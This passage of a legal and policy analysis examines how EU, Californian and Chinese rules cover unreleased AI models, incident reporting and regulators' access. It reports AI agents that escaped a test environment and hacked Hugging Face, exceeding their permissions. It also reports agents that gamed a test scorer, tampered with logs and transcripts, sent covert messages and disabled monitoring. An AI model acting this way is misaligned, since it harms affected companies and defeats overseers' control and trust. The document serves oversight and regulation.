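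CMS also asked whether the Act would cover a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack software there, on the ground that its output is "used in the Union". A more ordinary example is a partner in Seattle that sends a list of software flaws found by the model to its security team in Paris. In both cases, the output provision wouldn't by itself create the Act's duties for GPAI models.

Regnier's appeal to the Code has a similar limit, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act to a model that the Act doesn't cover. His remark to reporters also isn't a legal position. He perhaps meant that a signatory's framework has to take internal models into account.

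The two laws can therefore classify the same access differently. If a developer lets an American charity use a new model for free to scan the charity's software, that is a deployment under SB 53, but the EU Act does not apply. Suppose the developer instead gives an unfinished version to 20 Spanish companies for a month, mainly to collect reports of the model's mistakes. In California that is arguably evaluation, so no transparency report is due. In the EU, the developer would have trouble relying on the testing exclusion, because it has supplied businesses in the Union as part of its own business and they have used the model for real work.

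### A shelved model that trains its successors

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Suppose OpenAI keeps the weights and uses the model to write and grade training data for later models.

Whether the EU Act covers GPT-6.1 Astra may depend on how OpenAI made it. If it is GPT-6 Astra with more training, as the version number suggests but doesn't prove, the Commission's guidelines treat the two as one model. The duties would then continue for the shelved version despite its cancelled release, provided OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra in the Union. If OpenAI started again with a new pre-training run, GPT-6.1 Astra is a separate model that never reached the market, and its coverage depends on the disputed question of whether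 the Act applies to internal use.

OpenAI could then argue that a model rejected after testing never got past the research stage, so Article 3(63) excludes it. This would be persuasive for a model that sits on a disk, or one that staff run only to find out what went wrong. It is less persuasive once the developer uses the model for other work, such as generating training data for a successor. That work would also be hard to call inessential under Recital 97, since training data is more closely connected to the product than a coding assistant is. Engineers can rewrite a coding agent's work by hand before launch, but what a successor learns from the shelved model's answers becomes part of the weights that customers use. However, if all this happens in California and no staff in the Union have access, the developer can make the same argument about location as in the first case.

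The reason for shelving a model also matters. A developer might withhold a model because strangers could misuse it, and reasonably conclude that 50 trusted researchers can use it safely. But a model that exceeds its authorised scope could do so just as easily inside the company. Under the Code, a signatory may use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, so OpenAI would need to explain why a failing that stopped the release didn't also stop the internal work. Tighter permissions and closer monitoring might be a sufficient explanation.

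California's SB 53 clearly covers a shelved model used to produce training data for the next model, because the law's duties apply to stored weights as well as internal use. Producing the data is plainly both "internal use" of the shelved model and "development" of the next one, though the developer might object that it is only development.

The successor's status is less obvious, because SB 53 counts the compute of a preceding model only when the developer modifies that model. Take two successors:

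- The developer fine-tunes the shelved model's weights with another 10^25 operations. The total is 5.1 x 10^26, so the result is a frontier model from the start.
- The developer trains a new model from scratch with 8 x 10^25 operations, using the shelved model's answers as data. On the wording, the 5 x 10^26 operations behind those answers don't count. The new model stays below 10^26, and its release requires no transparency report.

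A developer could therefore pass on much of a shelved model's capability through a product that SB 53 doesn't treat as a frontier model. The developer's summaries to Cal OES would still cover the shelved model, but they don't have to include what it helped to build.

### A Chinese model sold only to businesses

The Interim Measures don't define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover a developer in Hangzhou that starts selling its internal model to other companies.

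A regulator could use the text to argue that "the public" means anyone outside the developer. Article 22 of the Chinese rules defines users as "organizations and individuals", so a company can be a user. It also covers services offered through APIs, which is how businesses usually buy access.

The developer can reply that the word "public" would then add nothing, since every customer is outside the developer. Several of the duties, such as preventing addiction in minors and handling complaints from the public, also suit consumers much better than factories. The Article 2 exemption would let a steelmaker build a model for its own engineers without any duties, so it would be strange if buying the same model created duties for the seller. On balance, the developer's reading is better for a negotiated contract with a single company whose staff are the only users.

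Other sales are closer to a public service. If a bank uses the model in a chatbot for its account holders, the bank is offering a public service, and the developer, as its technical supporter, may have to file the algorithm. If any business can register online and pay by card, the developer has little way of knowing who its users are, and a regulator could reasonably treat them as the public. Even then, a tool for scheduling blast furnaces is very unlikely to sway public opinion, so the developer would need little more than the service agreement that Article 9 requires with each registered user.

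The EU Act does not distinguish between businesses and the public. The developer of the Hangzhou model has no duties under the Act if all its customers are in China, but one sale to a manufacturer in Stuttgart would place the model on the Union market and trigger the duties for models with systemic risk.

SB 53 is harder to apply, because its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location. Anyone who has trained a large enough model fits it, whether in Hangzhou or San Francisco, and selling a model to businesses counts as deploying it. But Californian courts generally presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature intended it to, and nothing in the definition suggests that intention. A developer with no Californian customers, staff or servers could probably argue successfully that SB 53 doesn't apply to it. If it sold to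 a company in Los Angeles, the Attorney General would have a much stronger case for requiring at least the transparency report, though collecting a penalty could be difficult if the developer had no assets in the United States.

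## What must be reported when an unreleased model causes an incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The main attacker was a model that OpenAI never planned to release. In the EU, whether a developer has to report an attack like this depends mainly on the model's market status. In California it depends on the kind of harm, and in China on the damage to a computer network.

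### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the unreleased model Internal Model 1 (IM1). It is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released to the public that month, which played a smaller part in the attack. Both models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws.

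On 9 July, the agents entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The next day they found exposed Hugging Face credentials, and on 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They obtained limited private data, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found no effect on its customers' other models and datasets.

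Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the investigation and limited it to 7–13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

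Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity only on 19 July, and its staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI therefore learned that its models were responsible at least four days after Hugging Face knew about the attack.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, after a review of more than 140,000 evaluation runs found that Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations. A configuration error had given the models internet access, and they got in through weak passwords or unprotected entry points. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest breach to April. In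 September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

The table gives the deadlines OpenAI would have faced if every rule had applied and every reporting period had started on 20 July, when it learned that its models were involved. The Chinese row is for a hypothetical company in Hangzhou in OpenAI's position.

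| Rule | Who gets the report | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days | 25 July |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days | 4 August |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | 21 July |
| Chinese incident reporting measures, ordinary network operator | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 20 July, or early on 21 July |

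### Serious incidents under the EU Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice turns this into a number of days, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

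- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident and sends a final version within 60 days after that.

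The attack on Hugging Face clearly belongs in the five-day category. It fits less well under the Act, because the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) covers the other harms in the list above but doesn't mention cyberattacks. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that breaking into a company and taking a small amount of data isn't a serious incident under the Act. OpenAI would find this argument awkward to make because it has signed the Code. If the data included personal information about Europeans, the definition's reference to fundamental rights might apply.

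OpenAI seems to have told the Commission in time. The Financial Express quotes an EU official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public. For OpenAI, that means no later than 21 July. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. But a notification doesn't prove that the Act required one. According to act legal, the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company has good reason to file one even when it doubts it has to.

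OpenAI's handling of other incidents is less reassuring. Its agents spent two months writing roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, months after it happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesman then said OpenAI had filed an incident report, but declined to say when. The delay matters less if the event wasn't reportable, and the Code's categories of security breach and serious harm don't fit it very well. Soares, citing Euractiv, writes that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI submitted no report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

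The deadlines also depend heavily on when a company counts as knowing about an incident. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. The team had seen earlier events, not the attack on Hugging Face itself, so the five-day reporting period for the attack probably still began on 19 or 20 July. For the earlier events, the AI Office could argue that OpenAI knew when the team did.

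Anthropic found its April breach only because it reviewed old test runs. The Code's reporting deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never miss one. The duty to monitor models is supposed to prevent this, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a company should have looked sooner.

The duty to report already existed in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until August. OpenAI could therefore object to a fine for a report that was a few days late in July. Its objection would be weaker if a report was still missing in September, because the failure would have continued after the Commission gained the power to fine.

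### The information requests

The AI Office sent two sets of formal requests in late August. One went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler dates them to 24 August. The Commission didn't publicly name the companies that received the second set.

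On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin that day that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that Virkkunen had told the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape.

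These are the same three subjects as in August, so Euronews may be describing the August requests and not a new round. If so, "investigation" is a rather strong word for questions sent to several leading developers. Hardwareluxx notes that the legal form of the requests isn't public and that the Commission hasn't found any breach of the Act.

### Whether the Act covers an escaped model

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a dispute, reported by Euronews, over whether the Act applies when a model escapes during development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act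 during testing, but that it can be enforced if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory, and that the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

The Commission can point out that Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release, doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that agents that log in to another company's servers are acting in the real world. But Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. OpenAI had built a simulated environment and wanted its agents to stay there, so the accident doesn't easily fit that definition. MLex (2026) considers it unclear how Article 2(8) applies to an escape.

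Even if the Commission won this point and the exemption didn't apply, the Act would cover the model only if someone had placed it on the market or put a system containing it into service in the Union. That requirement is a bigger difficulty for the Commission. The official's test, an effect on the EU market, resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, but such an effect isn't one of the conditions that bring a model under the Act. IM1's attack on Hugging Face is very different from OpenAI supplying the model to Hugging Face.

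Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, compared the Act with the EU's Product Liability Directive when he spoke to Soares. Under the directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control. The second approach seems fairer to victims, but regulators would have to judge how carefully a developer contains its models, and Article 2(1) doesn't make that a condition for coverage. Laws on dangerous pathogens apply to the laboratory before anything leaks, so the virus comparison is a good reason to amend the Act but doesn't help much in interpreting it either.

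Scannell's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already released that model in the EU when its agents copied Hugging Face's data, the exemption for testing before release no longer applied. If the release came some days later, the Commission could rely on its view, repeated to Soares in September, that the duties begin with pre-training. The tested version had fewer safeguards than the public one, but the Commission's guidelines treat both as the same model. OpenAI therefore probably had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, if the attack counts as a serious incident.

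A report on only the GPT-5.6 Sol agents' part in the incident would be almost useless, because they were reproducing an exploit from an attack that IM1 agents led. Article 55 requires "relevant information" about an incident, which here surely includes information about IM1. The AI Office can therefore ask about IM1 without first proving that the Act covers it, which it could not have done on this basis if IM1 had acted alone.

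IM1 may also be more closely related to OpenAI's products than it seems. OpenAI says IM1 is one of several research models for which it began reinforcement learning in May and June, but doesn't identify the pre-trained model it started from in its summary of the incident. If IM1 came out of the same large pre-training run as a model that OpenAI sells in Europe, the two would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and the reporting duty would cover IM1 directly. The AI Office might therefore learn more by asking which pre-trained model IM1 started from than by arguing over its escape.

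The wording of the Act probably supports Scannell on models unconnected to anything on sale, and the Commission on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same reasoning would cover Anthropic's Opus 4.7 if the company was already selling it in the EU. The Commission's two public statements are also hard to reconcile, because a duty that begins with pre-training means little if the Commission won't enforce it during testing. However, the official may only have meant that the office prefers to use its limited staff on cases with real effects. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that the broad interpretation could lead to the first court cases between the Commission and the developers.

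### California's critical safety incidents

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving any of its frontier models, released or not, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident was connected with internal use. OpenAI hasn't published IM1's training compute, but a model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol very likely exceeds 10^26 operations. However, the statute limits critical safety incidents to four kinds.

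**Stolen or altered weights.** Accessing, modifying or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, but nobody was hurt, so this category doesn't cover the incident even if they could have reached model weights.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The attack closely fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the models evaded their developer's control. But nothing in the published accounts suggests harm anywhere near the definition's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

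**Loss of control.** In the ordinary sense, OpenAI lost control of its agents for more than a week, but this category doesn't apply either because the statute again requires death or bodily injury.

**Deception of the developer.** The last category covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if it causes no injury. The behaviour must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

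There is some evidence of deception. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheated answers and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A scorer isn't obviously a "control", since it only marks the test. Developers use logs and transcripts to monitor their models, so falsifying them fits the statute better. Secret messages between agents are harder to classify, because a model can break a rule without deceiving anyone about it.

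OpenAI could argue that the exception for evaluations applies because the incident began in a test designed to make models hack. But "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to test whether models can exploit software. The exception makes sense for a test in which researchers tempt a model to disable its monitor to see whether it does. If it covered all deception during evaluations, developers would have to report very little from the period when they are most likely to discover such behaviour.

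It is harder to say whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. But these agents were trying to pass a test, which is very different from causing 50 deaths. The statute doesn't specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as material. A developer could reasonably conclude that a swarm able to take over several clusters at another company has raised the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Because the category covers increased risk, it would be strange to read it as requiring an actual catastrophe.

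Cal OES took a different view at the legislative hearing on 10 August, but the evidence about logs and transcripts wasn't public until OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings on 26 August. That evidence strengthens the case for a report under the deception category, although the case remains open to dispute.

If the category applies, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. The 24-hour deadline covers only an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which nobody has alleged here. There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES, but a report might not become public because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act.

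Anthropic's three incidents are even less likely to qualify. They caused no known injuries, and any deception in getting in through a weak password targets the victim's computer rather than the developer. The German wiki raises the same problem. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover those events, and he wants legislators to expand them.

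Other laws may fill part of the gap. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack broke California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October. Both steps came after the attack was public, whereas a reporting duty is meant to inform the authorities of incidents they wouldn't otherwise hear about.

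### A Chinese developer in the same position

If the Hangzhou developer's unreleased model broke into a Chinese company's servers during a test, the Interim Measures wouldn't apply, but China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents could still require a report. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. They cover harm to networks, systems or data from causes such as attacks, software flaws and human error, with no exception for research or testing.

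China's deadlines are much shorter than those in the EU or California. An ordinary network operator has at most four hours to report an incident to the provincial cyberspace office. If the incident affects critical information infrastructure, such as an important power or banking network, the operator has one hour. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts and add the rest later. It must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

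These deadlines apply only to incidents that are at least "relatively major", the second-lowest of four levels. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than five million yuan, roughly $700,000. The limited private data taken from Hugging Face wouldn't obviously meet the first condition. The second is easier to meet because rebuilding several clusters and replacing their credentials is expensive, though this depends on which costs count as direct losses.

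The Measures are written for the operator of the affected network, so the company the model attacked would have the clearest duty to report. The developer would have its own duty if the agents had also damaged its internal systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over a research cluster. If the agents had damaged only the other company's servers, the developer could argue that the incident wasn't on its network. It could make a similar argument if the victim were abroad, although the authorities would probably disapprove if it didn't report an attack on a foreign company.

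A separate set of rules covers the software flaws that the agents discovered. Since September 2021, the maker of a network product has had to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of discovering it. The rules encourage others who find a flaw to report it, but don't require them to. The model's developer would therefore have to report a flaw its agents found only if it was in the developer's own product.

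A Chinese regulator could hear about such an incident days before its European or Californian counterparts, but the report would be about the network, covering the systems affected, the damage, the likely cause and the response. The model would be mentioned as part of the cause, but the Measures don't require the developer to report what else the model can do, whether staff are still using it or how the developer plans to contain it. If the agents had caused too little damage to reach the reporting threshold, the developer wouldn't have to report the escape, however capable the model had proved to be.

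## How regulators can check what a developer runs internally

Regulators depend largely on developers for information about internal models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. The EU, California and China have no such inspectors inside AI companies.

### The circular problem

A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for internal models. To show that the law applies, the regulator may need to know how much compute the developer used, what the model can do and what staff use it for. The developer holds this information, and the regulator often can't demand it before showing that the law applies.

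The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. If the bill became law, a company could ignore it for years unless an employee reported the violation or the company released the model.

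This worry is less convincing for the best-known developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are known to train frontier models. But officials don't know which unreleased models exist or who uses them. In the EU, those facts can determine whether the AI Act applies. If the AI Office asks about an unreleased model, the developer can reply that the Act doesn't cover it. The facts that might prove otherwise, such as whether engineers in Dublin use the model to write training code, are in the developer's own access logs.

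Developers can less easily give this reply under SB 53, because whether the law applies depends on revenue and compute, but California still has to find out how much compute a developer used. The problem hardly arises under China's Interim Measures, because they apply to public services, which are easy to see.

### Models that change between reports

Even when a regulator's jurisdiction is undisputed, its information about a model can be out of date. Kwon and Casper point out that rules usually assume a stable product, which a company assesses once and reviews occasionally, but an internal model can keep changing.

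Suppose a developer assesses an internal coding agent on 31 March, finds that it completes 40% of a set of research tasks, and sends Cal OES a summary. The next summary is due on 30 June. During those 13 weeks, the developer fine-tunes the agent every week on its own code, and each round raises the score by two percentage points. The developer also gives the agent new permissions and treats each one as routine. Under the developer's framework, a change is material only if it raises the score by more than five points.

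| End of week | Tasks completed | Latest permission | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Read the company's code | – | – |
| 3 | 46% | Edit experimental code | 2 points | 6 points |
| 6 | 52% | Start small training runs | 2 points | 12 points |
| 9 | 58% | Call other AI agents | 2 points | 18 points |
| 13 | 66% | Start large training runs | 2 points | 26 points |

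No single update comes near the limit, so the developer never reassesses the agent. By 30 June the agent can start large training runs, but Cal OES still has only the March description. Cal OES may not get a new one, since there is no new assessment to summarise. The statute lets the developer set the limit, and the developer's framework must describe how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

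The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness, because a developer must reassess only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds.

One solution is to compare every update with the last version the developer *assessed*. With the same five-point limit, the agent would need a new assessment after weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12. Four assessments a quarter would take much less work than thirteen, and Cal OES would have assessments to read. The rule would still depend on choosing a good test. It also works poorly when several teams fine-tune their own copies of the agent, since no single version then represents them all.

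Kwon and Casper suggest other triggers, such as signs of sophisticated deception or a new high-stakes use, but warn that companies could train models to pass the tests. They also suggest keeping auditable logs of every modification. A regulator could use them to detect the gradual change in the example fairly cheaply, but would need staff who can interpret them.

### What each regulator can obtain

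| Regulator | Receives without asking | Can demand | Can check for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports | Nothing more under SB 53 | Nothing |
| California's Attorney General | Reports from protected employees | Documents, by subpoena | Whatever an investigation or lawsuit brings out |
| AI Office | Notifications and frameworks; Model Reports at market placement | Documents and information from GPAI providers | Models, through its own evaluations; premises, for some AI systems |
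| Cyberspace Administration of China | Algorithm filings for some public services | Explanations of the data and algorithm behind a public service | The public service |

The AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider of GPAI models to provide documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can then require corrective measures or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks the 3% fine.

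Article 75a adds interviews and inspections of a provider's premises, but only for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. These include systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as an internal coding agent. If the company has put its agent into service in Dublin, inspectors could therefore have grounds to visit. They would have little to enforce, though, because the serious duties apply to the model inside the agent, and the power to inspect premises doesn't cover models.

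Cal OES has much weaker powers. It gets internal-use summaries without the underlying test results, methods or logs, and has no means of verifying them. Kwon and Casper note that it may pass reports on to other agencies, but that provision of the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, mentions only incident reports and employees' reports, not the summaries. It is therefore unclear whether Cal OES may send a suspicious summary to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over it.

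Attorney General Rob Bonta instead opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

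No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major lab has identified, and that the company will keep working constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply regardless of a model's training compute or whether it has been released. General laws like these largely avoid the circular problem. But he began investigating after the attack became public, so the case is no evidence that a subpoena can uncover an undisclosed model.

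According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites in the complaint OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator that obtains all of a developer's logs could still miss what an agent did while monitoring was off.

In China, the power to inspect and question providers covers only services offered to the public. The ethics rules may reveal that a project exists without giving the government a way to test the model.

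### Employees who report problems

An employee may be the only person outside management who can tell a regulator that an internal model exists. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under section 1107.1, a developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the statute to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on each investigation.

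The definition leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a problem. An engineer who sees an agent disable its monitor while it writes training code may not be covered, because she may have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, but much alarming behaviour by a model isn't illegal. She could also use the Cal OES incident form, which is open to the public, but Cal OES doesn't have to review public reports. New York's equivalent law has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper.

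The AI Office's tool is open to more people. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes it as a channel for engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a GPAI provider, who can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office's other two channels aren't anonymous and are of little use here. Its general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties for GPAI models, and the other channel is for companies that build on someone else's model, which no outside company does with an internal model. A single report that staff in Dublin use an unreleased model to write training code could give the AI Office the fact it needs to claim jurisdiction.

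Employees who report anonymously can still fear being identified. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, section 1107.1 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom a covered employee may safely report.

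### Registration and audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. Registration costs almost nothing and partly solves the circular problem, because a large frontier developer that doesn't register has already broken the law.

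But a register of companies doesn't list their models. Two years is also a long time when a developer can finish several models within months. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a developer with its staff and servers elsewhere might avoid it. A register of every training run above 10^26 operations would give regulators far more information for little extra work.

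Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor can compare what a company promised with what its staff did, which neither a register nor a summary allows. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's tests for long-range autonomy instead of arguing about the company's wording. But a company can easily pass an audit of compliance with its own framework if that framework is vague, and a model may change the week after an annual audit.

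Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that some evaluators have published an open letter opposing such ties. Paying auditors from a public fund would reduce this conflict of interest, though taxpayers or the industry would have to finance it.

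### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether a company's monitors cover every internal use. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits from this argument, but it is right about the timing.

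Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

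Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Still, deep access has already produced a second opinion that a regulator would want and would not get from a company's own summary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

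OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control during training, tests and internal use | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
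| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most relevant to internal deployment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. If an employee tells the team something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow the team to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

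Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to assess a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one internal-only model. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its public report can cover only released models. The terms don't provide for sending a copy to any regulator. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

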